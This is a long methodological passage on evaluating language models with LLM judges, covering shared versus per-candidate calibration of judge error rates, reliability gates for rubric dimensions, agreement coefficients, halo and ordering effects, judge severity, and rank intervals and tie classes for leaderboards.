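Most of the mismatch in biology came from sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B accepted the same share of Gemma 3's, so the cause may lie in Gemma 3's answers, which might, for example, skip steps in their explanations. The judges assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key records only whether the final choice was right.

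Using each candidate's own error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula removed the confident error but made the intervals too wide to be informative. With Mistral Large in biology, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, and one of its two intervals in the table missed the true value. An unlucky split of the questions probably explains the overestimate. PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels when J is low, and Fiedler's figures imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the calibration questions. Both judges used the same split, so their similar overestimates are not independent evidence against PPI++.

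### Checking the difference in J

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, along with the difference between candidates and its interval. An interval that excludes zero, as in biology, is a strong warning against shared calibration, but one that contains zero is much weaker evidence for it. In mathematics, both intervals contained zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead with both judges.

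A shared correction can make a comparison worse even when the judge has the same J on both candidates, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, so differences in the two can cancel. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on A, and 0.8 and 0.8 on B. J is 0.60 for both. If both candidates are right 60% of the time, their raw scores are 66% and 56%, and the shared correction widens this 10-point gap to 16.7 points, although the candidates are equally good.

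Fiedler's engineering questions show a partial version of this. Mistral Large's difference in J was −0.104, with an interval from −0.245 to 0.038. But its specificity was 0.637 on Gemma 3 and 0.796 on Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which would also have revealed the problem with Mistral Large in mathematics. But it would have missed the false lead with Gemma 4 31B in mathematics, where the intervals for both differences contained zero.

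The other reason is sample size. In the opening example with A and B, the true difference in J is 0.10. With 100 labels of each type for each candidate, 400 in all, the interval for that difference is about ±0.16, so it would usually contain zero. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take roughly 3,900 labels. The same number of human labels on random outputs from the two candidates would measure the gap directly to within about 3 points, without a judge. A thorough check can therefore require more labels than shared calibration saves, unless the result also covers many later comparisons.

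### Old error rates and new versions

Developers are especially likely to reuse calibration when they upgrade a system, because they already have labels for the old version. Li tested such reuse on coding agents, which are language models that edit software to fix reported bugs. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, runs tests to decide whether each fix works. Li chose 20 pairs of successive public versions in advance and had three judges assess their fixes for 250 bugs.

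Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error in the gap between them from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and pair. Noise from the correction explains only part of this. In simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the version, correction multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with about 5 in the real data. The three judges also had low median J, between 0.19 and 0.38. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only about 87% of the cases because of an outage. On those cases, correction raised its average error much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

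The judges' errors tended to favor upgraded agents. On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Error rates measured on a weaker predecessor therefore understate how often the judge will accept the new version's failed fixes. The tests are also imperfect labels. A separate model disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted, though not more often for stronger agents.

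Shared calibration did less damage on AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels. The average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and correction made 58% of comparisons worse.

A single habit can make a judge's errors differ between candidates. In Li's customer-service test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 9.0 percentage points more of the retail tasks than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Sol, the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the benchmark didn't penalize. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations can't correct for this habit, because GPT-4o rarely had it.

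### Comparing candidates on the same prompts

When two candidates answer the same prompts, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each prompt and resample whole prompts, keeping both verdicts together. In Li's coding data, the true outcomes of two versions had a correlation of about 0.62. If their variances are equal, pairing cuts the variance of the gap by about 62% and makes the interval about 38% narrower. Pairing does not change δ.

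People can also remove δ by labeling both candidates' outputs on a random sample of prompts. For each prompt, PPI++ then uses the difference between the two human labels as its target and the difference between the judge's two verdicts as its predictor. The estimate remains valid even if the judge errs differently on each candidate, because the human labels measure those errors directly.

Li found that judges add little to this paired design. With 80 labeled coding tasks, the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++. Plain PPI widened it to 19.8 points. Two versions usually succeed or fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. The median correlation between the judges' scores and the true scores was 0.31 for single scores and 0.21 for paired differences.

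Small gaps therefore still take many labeled pairs to measure, even with a judge. Li gives the example of two versions that differ in outcome on 25% of tasks and by 5 points overall. Detecting that gap on future tasks with 80% probability takes about 778 labeled pairs without a judge and 613 with a fairly informative one.

### When is reuse defensible?

Reuse assumes that the judge's error rates carry over from one dataset to the other. Lee and colleagues call this assumption "mild and realistic" because evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it "confusion-matrix stability" and confirms their finding that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays almost unbiased when only the share of positive labels changes.

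Neither result shows that error rates stay the same when the candidate changes. Lee and colleagues held those rates fixed by design when they simulated a shift. Fiedler and Li measured the rates across candidates and often found large differences. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the assumption of constant error rates looks much less realistic for a new candidate than for a new batch of outputs from the same one.

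Lee and colleagues' tests on real votes don't settle the matter either, because the tests appear to calibrate each candidate on its own comparisons. The correction changed the order of six chatbots, which one shared set of error rates could not do. The tests also show that noise alone can make a corrected ranking worse. With 10% of the labels used for calibration, correction cut the share of random splits in which GPT-4.1's scores reproduced the human ranking from 86% to 46%. With 40% used for calibration, correction raised that share from 61% to 75%.

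Sharing a calibration set between candidates is attractive because it saves labels. If each set needs 200 labels, ten candidates need 2,000 labels with separate calibration and 200 with shared calibration. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes calibrating once and then evaluating further systems with only the judge. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem, because Fiedler proves that PPI++ with shared calibration is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen. An evaluator can instead split a fixed number of labels between candidates, as Fiedler did for PPI++, and accept wider intervals.

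*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) estimates older models' scores from human comparisons, models how each judge's verdicts relate to those scores, and uses the judges' comparisons to place a new model on the same scale. This method requires the relationship to hold for the new model too. Even then, more judge comparisons can't remove the uncertainty in the scores estimated from human comparisons.

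If sensitivity and specificity each differ between two candidates by at most d, using the same calibration for both can shift the corrected gap by at most d/J, apart from sampling error. With a J of 0.90 and a d of 2 points, the limit is 2.2 points, which is acceptable for a claimed lead of 10. With a J of 0.60 and a d of 5 points, the limit is 8.3 points, so a lead of 5 could be entirely false. Estimating d requires labels on several similar candidates. Among Li's 35 coding agents, the share of failed fixes that GPT-5 mini accepted ranged from 9.5% to 90%, so one agent's error rates would be useless for correcting many of the others.

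## Which parts of a rubric are reliable enough to report?

A judge's errors differ between the dimensions of a rubric as well as between candidates. Developers often publish a separate score for each dimension, such as accuracy or tone, to show where a model is strong or weak. But a judge that measures accuracy well may measure completeness badly. A reliability gate is a requirement, set in advance, that a dimension must meet before the evaluator reports its score.

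### Eleven criteria in a Rwandan clinical study

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians score about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. Five language models and a separate group of clinicians had written the answers. The evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including knowledge recall, omission of important information and potential for demographic bias. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any criterion on which their scores differed by more than a point.

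The judges were very consistent from run to run, with an average kappa of 0.90. Their average kappa with the clinicians was only 0.22.

Averaged over all criteria, Claude 4.1 Opus looked close to the clinicians, with odds of giving a higher score that were 0.88 times theirs (1 would mean no difference). It looked much worse on individual criteria. Williams and colleagues had decided in advance to call a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.20 points of theirs. Claude met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. Claude was too lenient on some of the remaining criteria and too harsh on others, so its errors partly cancelled in the overall figure.

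Combining the judges helped only a little. The best weighted average of their scores was equivalent on five criteria, and an equal-weight average was equivalent on one. Five may be an overestimate, because the weights were apparently fitted to the same clinicians' scores used to test them.

Potential for demographic bias was the clearest failure. Almost every judge gave almost every answer a perfect score, but the clinicians found bias in some answers. Even if the clinicians were too strict, scores this uniform can't show which candidate is less biased. An evaluator who saw only the judges' scores might easily conclude all the candidates were free of bias.

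The equivalence test is also fairly easy to pass, because it compares only averages. A judge that gave every answer the clinicians' average score would pass on all 11 criteria without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

More specific criteria might make scores more reliable. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria tested. HealthBench uses yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right dosage. But the two studies also used different judges and different tests of equivalence, so the difference in rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

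### Averages that hide a weak dimension

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared an LLM judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on answers to questions about eye conditions. The judge's kappa with the ophthalmologist was 0.79 for accuracy, 0.79 for empathy and 0.44 for completeness. The average of the three, 0.67, is not close to any of them. The trainee's kappa with the ophthalmologist was 0.66, 0.65 and 0.57 respectively. The judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the trainee did on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness.

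The gap between human and LLM-judge scores can be largest on the dimensions that matter most for safety. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) found that people and two OpenAI judges gave telephone-support agents similar average scores for efficiency. On two safety measures, however, people's average scores were three to six times the judges' averages.

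Describing results in words can also hide a weak criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* calls reliability on SummEval, a set of news article summaries, consistently high, at 0.81 to 0.94. That range fits relevance, fluency and coherence. But on the fourth criterion, consistency with the article, four of the seven judges have reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.66 in the paper's own results.

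### Choosing a coefficient

The right coefficient depends on the scale and on how many graders scored each item.

| Coefficient | Best suited to |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades from two graders who scored the same items |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders and most types of scale, even with missing scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, when the evaluator wants to separate sources of error |
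| Item response model | Ordered grades from several prompts or judges, when the steps between grades may be uneven |

Quadratically weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so a 1 against a 5 costs 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference between graders) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose a judge's scores and a clinician's both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If their averages are equal, the average squared difference between their scores is 0.4, compared with 2 expected by chance, so κ_w is 0.80. If the judge is one point harsher on every answer, the two figures rise to 1.4 and 3, and κ_w falls to 0.53, but the correlation stays at 0.8 because a constant offset doesn't affect it.

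Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Williams and colleagues used it for their full set of graders because each clinician had scored only some of the answers. They used weighted kappa to compare individual pairs of graders.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Its value depends on what the evaluator counts as error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit, had 12 judges each score 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays, including their topics, had a variance of 14,552. Differences in the judges' overall severity added 4,048, disagreements about particular essays or topics added 3,716, and differences between runs added 1,877. These four variances give three quite different ICCs.

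| Claim | What counts as error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge would give similar scores again | Differences between runs | 0.91 |
| Another judge would order the essays similarly | Run differences and disagreements about particular essays | 0.72 |
| Another judge would give similar scores | All of these and severity | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.7, these scores would be reliable enough to support a claim about how the essays rank, but not about their absolute quality.

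An ICC can also describe either a single score or an average of several. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition for automatic judges of long reports. The paper reports an ICC of 0.76 for readability scores averaged over two human annotators. The Spearman–Brown formula implies an ICC of about 0.61 for a single annotator.

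An item response model estimates a hidden quality θ for each item. In the graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses, the probability that the judge gives grade k or higher is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here α measures how sharply the judge separates better items from worse ones, and β_k is the quality at which grade k or higher becomes more likely than not. The paper fits α and the β values separately for four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Comparing the fits can show whether small changes to the prompt shift the grades.

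The model's reliability figure is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty about them. It depends heavily on the number of grades on the scale. GPT-4o's reliability for the naturalness of chatbot replies was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Because all four prompts went to the same judge, the model treats any error the judge repeats under all four as part of an item's quality.

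### Building a reliability gate

A gate for one dimension can work as follows:

1. Choose a coefficient that fits the scale and the claim.
2. Score a sample of items at least twice, changing whatever should not matter, such as the run, the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria. Calculate the coefficient and its 95% interval.
3. Compare the lower end of the interval with a limit chosen beforehand.
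4. Check the scores against ground truth separately, looking at both the average bias and the agreement on individual items.

Suppose an evaluator scores the completeness of 60 answers under two wordings of the prompt, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.78. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.86. If the lower end must be at least 0.70, completeness does not pass, even though the estimate is well above 0.70. With 200 answers and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.83 and completeness would pass. The minimum to pass at this correlation is about 125 answers.

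When the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator can score more items. When the whole interval is below the limit, the dimension has failed. Williams and colleagues make the same distinction in their equivalence test, which classifies a judge as equivalent, harsh, lenient or inconclusive.

If several answers respond to the same question, the evaluator should resample whole questions. Williams and colleagues resampled individual answers instead. Up to six answers shared each question, so their interval for agreement among the clinicians, 0.54 to 0.56, is probably too narrow.

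The more dimensions a rubric has, the more likely it is that at least one passes by chance. If 11 dimensions all have a true reliability exactly at the limit, each passes about 2.5% of the time. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 24%. Using a stricter interval for each dimension reduces this risk.

The accuracy check has to be separate because a dimension can easily be reliable without being valid. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, judges of generated images had the highest reliabilities in the study, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same images. Checking only reliability would have passed every image criterion.

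The gate also needs a rule for scores that barely vary. If a judge gives every answer a 5, most reliability coefficients are undefined because they divide by the variance, which is zero. The evaluator should treat this as a failure until there is evidence that the judge can give lower scores. For demographic bias, the evaluator could add answers with a known bias and check whether the judge marks them down.

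### Where the limits of 0.667, 0.7 and 0.8 come from

The limits of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which people sort texts or broadcasts into categories. His 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*, suggested relying on variables with a reliability above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. Later editions give the lower limit as 0.667. The limits come from the working policy of an earlier study of television, not from a calculation.

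The 0.7 limit usually comes from Jum Nunnally's *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally wrote that a reliability of 0.7 was enough for early research. He recommended 0.8 for basic research and at least 0.9 for tests used to make decisions about individual people. In the 1967 edition, he had accepted 0.5 or 0.6 for early research.

All three limits are therefore conventions, devised for human coders or psychological tests. Researchers now apply them to LLM judges with little further argument. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* follows psychometric convention in calling a reliability above 0.7 acceptable. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same number in a validity score, which gives no credit for a reliability of 0.70 and full credit for 0.95.

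The Rwandan clinicians' alpha was 0.55, below even the lowest of the three limits, although discussion had brought each pair of scores to within a point. If nearly all the answers deserved a 4 or a 5, a one-point difference would be as large as the whole range of quality, so even careful graders could get a low alpha. A judge's agreement with people is therefore easier to interpret alongside the agreement between people on the same dimension.

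### How the same judge can pass and fail

Reliability as a share of variance has two ingredients:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + error variance)

Suppose a judge's error variance is 0.04. If the variance of the candidates' true scores is 0.16, reliability is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. If the same judge grades candidates whose true scores have a variance of only 0.04, reliability is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. The judge's typical error is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2 points, in both cases. If the minimum acceptable reliability is 0.7, the dimension passes for the varied candidates and fails for the similar ones. Psychologists call this effect range restriction.

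A low coefficient for similar candidates indicates that their true scores typically differ by no more than the judge's errors, so a ranking of them would be mostly unreliable. A change in the coefficient doesn't by itself show that the judge has become better or worse, because a developer could raise it simply by adding a few very weak candidates.

In Zhu's checklist experiment, the reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the true verdicts. A rule requiring at least 0.7 would therefore have rejected even a judge that made no mistakes. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate scored 0.451, while one with a 20% error rate scored slightly higher, at 0.457, because the answers it graded varied more in quality.

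Some errors can raise the coefficient. KR-20 would have averaged 0.470 if the judge's mistakes had been scattered at random. It was 0.522 because the actual mistakes clustered within certain answers, which made them look like real differences in quality.

A study that uses one judge with one prompt has nothing to compare the judge's scores with. Zhu argues that only correct labels or changes to the judge's instructions can provide a comparison. Repeating the same prompt shows only the random variation between runs.

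Zhu recommends reporting how much the answers vary, the coefficient for the correct labels beside the judge's, and the judge's error rates for each checklist item. The error rates are probably the most useful for improving a rubric. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove many of the errors.

A gate should therefore include a limit on the error itself, in points on the scale. If a claim can tolerate a typical error of 0.25 points, the judge in the example passes with both sets of candidates. The reliability coefficient then shows whether the judge can distinguish between the candidates being compared.

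### Severity

A judge's severity is how harshly it scores compared with a reference. In Sunkavalli's audit, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, while the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them an average of 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen almost no sign of the 219-point difference in severity.

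The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the people who gave them. That makes the zero point uncertain but does not affect the gap between the judges. On American essays with two trained graders each, the graders' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

A judge's severity matters most when a score has to cross a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though the human reference passed them. Shifting its scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays cut that share to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when the human reference failed them. A single shift can't correct disagreements about particular essays. On some sets of essays, the judges were also harsher on good writing than on weak writing.

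A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels when candidates are compared with each other, but comparisons of one model's scores across dimensions are more easily distorted. A model may appear weak on completeness and strong on tone only because the judge grades completeness more harshly. An evaluator who wants to claim that completeness is the model's weakest area needs to know how harshly the judge grades each dimension.

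### When dimensions merge

Two dimensions can each be reliable and still measure the same thing. Feuer and colleagues had four LLM judges, all now old, grade Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of dimensions had rank correlations above 0.93. Correctness, completeness and style each had an internal consistency of about 0.90 or higher, well above a cutoff of 0.7. A reader who saw high scores on all three might think they showed separate strengths, even though the judge had mostly measured a single quality.

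High correlations between dimension scores don't prove that a judge confuses the dimensions, because a stronger model may write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled. A better test is to change one quality of an answer at a time. For example, adding repetition should lower the conciseness score and leave the correctness score unchanged.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the criterion. In 1,000 HealthBench conversations, it reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer the same. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be faulty, but faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

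One cause of merging is halo, in which a general impression of an answer influences its score on every dimension. Sunkavalli measured halo by predicting each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty. If a judge grades the dimensions independently, the errors in these predictions should be uncorrelated across dimensions. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

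It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. In Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison, the judges' 0.26 was higher than the human average of 0.15, but the human figure came from different essays and a different rubric. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same traits, the judges showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and treats the question as unresolved.

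Scoring each dimension in a separate call reduces halo. In an exploratory test with six inexpensive judges, it cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Feuer and colleagues scored dimensions separately and found that the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Separate calls may therefore matter more for a profile than for a ranking. They also multiply the number of judge calls by the number of dimensions.

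The order of criteria and grades in a rubric can also affect scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* and found that scores shifted with the order of the grades and, when one prompt covered several criteria, with the order of the criteria. They put each of five grades in each position equally often, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. Reordering the grades changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

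According to Chen and colleagues, the winning team at NTCIR-19 found that changing the order of the criteria moved scores far more than running the judge again. Re-runs in a fixed order therefore make a dimension look more reliable than it is. The team averaged scores from the original and reversed orders. Xu and colleagues found that a few random orders of the grades were enough. Among the judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as using ten.

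### What a weighted total can still support

A weighted total combines the dimension scores s_d using weights w_d:

total = Σ w_d s_d / Σ w_d

An automatic judge's total scores can agree well with people's totals even when its scores on one dimension do not. At NTCIR-19, automatic judges scored long research reports on four dimensions. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for the team with the best total scores and the team with the best readability scores.

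| Score | RSLIR | SCUNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Insight | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Instruction following | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.52 |

RSLIR's result supports using its total to rank reports of this kind by overall quality. It does not support claims about which report is more readable, and SCUNLP's judge was better on that dimension. For the three dimensions other than readability, people checked scores that a language model had suggested, which may have made those scores easier for another language model to match. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-following scores were produced this way too and their correlations were still low.

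A lead in the total score can be reliable even if one dimension's scores are not, as long as the other dimensions provide a large enough margin. Suppose readability is scored from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.15, and the other three dimensions put A ahead of B by 0.6 points in the total. B could overtake A only if it were more than 4 points more readable, since 0.6/0.15 is 4. If the evaluator can rule out a difference that large, A's lead holds without a reliable readability score. A margin above 1.5 points would hold whatever the readability scores were, since readability can add at most 1.5 points to the total.

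The evaluator can also drop the failed dimension and divide by the sum of the remaining weights. The new total should have a name that describes the remaining dimensions. For example, if overall quality was originally defined to include readability, a score based only on comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following should not be called overall quality.

Averaging several dimensions reduces error less when the judge has a halo effect, because its errors are then correlated across dimensions. With five equally weighted dimensions and independent errors of equal size, the error variance of the average is one-fifth that of a single dimension. If the errors are correlated at 0.26, as in Sunkavalli's audit, it is about two-fifths.

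A judge's overall verdict can't substitute for a weighted total of its dimension scores. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, the five dimension scores left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. A developer who publishes the overall verdict can't claim that it follows from the rubric.

Totals are least suitable when a failed dimension concerns safety. Suppose the 11 criteria in the Rwandan study had equal weights, and one candidate's answers deserved an average of 3 for demographic bias but received a 5 every time. Its total would be 0.18 points too high. Williams and colleagues treated a difference of 0.20 points on a single criterion as negligible, so the total could look accurate even though the judge had missed serious bias in the answers.

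## When should two candidates share a rank?

A score can pass its reliability gate and still be too imprecise to put every candidate in order. Suppose candidates A, B and C score 72, 69 and 66 out of 100 on the same prompts, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 2 points. A leaderboard would rank them first, second and third, but only A's lead over C is clearly larger than the noise. The evaluator could instead use tie classes, in which candidates too close to separate share a rank.

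### Testing every pair

An evaluator can work out which candidates to separate in four steps:

1. For each pair of candidates, subtract one score from the other on every prompt and average the differences.
2. Draw a new set of whole prompts at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and recalculate every average difference. Repeat this thousands of times. The procedure is a bootstrap, and the spread of the results gives the standard error of each difference.
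3. Calculate an interval for each difference, widened to allow for the number of pairs.
4. Separate two candidates only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

Comparing the candidates' individual intervals is a poor substitute for the first step. If each score has a standard error of 2 and the scores correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the difference between any two scores also has a standard error of 2. A's 95% interval (68.1 to 75.9) overlaps C's (62.1 to 69.9), even though the difference between A and C is three standard errors from zero.

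The third step matters because ten candidates make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 60% of the time. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, describe a correction that can reuse the bootstrap. In each resample, the evaluator measures how far every difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements is the critical value c, and the interval for each pair is

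difference ± c × standard error

All the intervals together contain their true differences about 95% of the time. For three equally noisy candidates, c is about 2.34, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison.

| Pair | Difference | Corrected 95% interval | Separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | −1.7 to 7.7 | No |
| B and C | 3 | −1.7 to 7.7 | No |
| A and C | 6 | 1.3 to 10.7 | Yes |

The result depends on how many candidates are in the table. With ten equally noisy candidates, c rises to about 3.16, so a gap has to exceed 6.3 points, and the 6-point gap between A and C is no longer enough to separate them. If the claim concerns only A's rank, only the nine comparisons with A count, so c is about 2.7 and the 6-point gap is large enough. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether to make claims about one candidate or the whole table.

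### Why ties do not form neat groups

Ties are not necessarily transitive. A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A is clearly better than C. No division into separate classes can respect all three results. If a class includes everyone connected by a chain of ties, A and C share a rank, and ten candidates spaced 3 points apart could end up in a single class with a spread of 27 points. If each class contains the highest remaining scorer and every remaining candidate tied with it, the classes are {A, B} and {C}. Applying the same rule from the bottom gives {A} and {B, C}, so B's rank depends on where the evaluator starts.

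One remedy is to let groups overlap. A gets the letter *a*, B gets *ab* and C gets *b*. Candidates that share a letter are not separated. This shows every pairwise result correctly, but B has no rank, and a long table can need many letters.

Another is to give each candidate an interval of possible ranks. Mogstad and colleagues derive it by counting:

best possible rank = 1 + number of candidates that are clearly better

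worst possible rank = total number of candidates − number that are clearly worse

A's rank is then 1–2, B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3. These intervals are easier to read than letters, but they don't show that A is clearly better than C, because A's and C's both include rank 2.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Albany comes last, clearly below three of the others, but its rank interval is 4–5 because the estimate for the remaining area, Jordan, is very imprecise. Similarly, a candidate with scores on only a few prompts can widen its competitors' rank intervals as well as its own.

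Mogstad and colleagues prove that recalculating the ranks in each bootstrap resample and reporting the middle 95%, instead of using pairwise tests, fails when candidates are tied or nearly tied. If ten candidates are equally good, one of them still comes first by luck, and it keeps ranking near the top in the resamples because they come from the same data. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties (*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, 2026), these bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

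The third remedy is fixed tiers, such as "70 and above" or "the top third". Tiers are the simplest remedy to read but also the easiest to misuse, because candidates on either side of a boundary may not be separated. With a boundary at 70, A and B would be in different tiers. Mogstad and colleagues examined an experiment in the Seattle area that helped low-income families move to neighborhoods in the top third for estimated upward mobility. The neighborhoods in that tier did not have statistically higher mobility than the rest, so the experimenters could not be confident that the families were moving to better places. Fixed tiers make more sense when the boundary has its own meaning, such as a pass mark. The evaluator then has to show that a candidate is above the mark, regardless of how other candidates scored.

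Rank intervals are the best default for a published table, with a separate statement about any pair whose order matters to the claim. They are also practical to produce, since *csranks* (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024) is free software for the methods of Mogstad and colleagues. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies these methods to language models. That paper labels the order of each pair "statistically resolved" or "unresolved", which is clearer than calling both candidates second.

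### How many neighboring ranks are real?

Ayyagari ran a version of this test on the nine adjacent pairs in each table of ten candidates. Each of 20,000 resamples drew prompts at random and used one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt, to simulate running the judge only once. A pair counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked candidate stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of resamples. Ayyagari then repeated the test twice, once varying only the prompts and once varying only the judge's runs.

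| Benchmark and judge | Both vary | Only prompts vary | Only runs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 7 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 4 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 2 | 0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 4 | 2 |

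The number of indistinguishable pairs ranged from four to six for Gemini, the main judge, and from two to seven across all the judges. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. The judge's noise could make up to four pairs indistinguishable, but prompt sampling had already done so for most of them.

These counts are probably low, because Ayyagari tested each pair separately without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also depend on the candidates, so "six of nine" is not a fixed property of Arena-Hard. The closer the ten models are in strength, the more ties they would produce.

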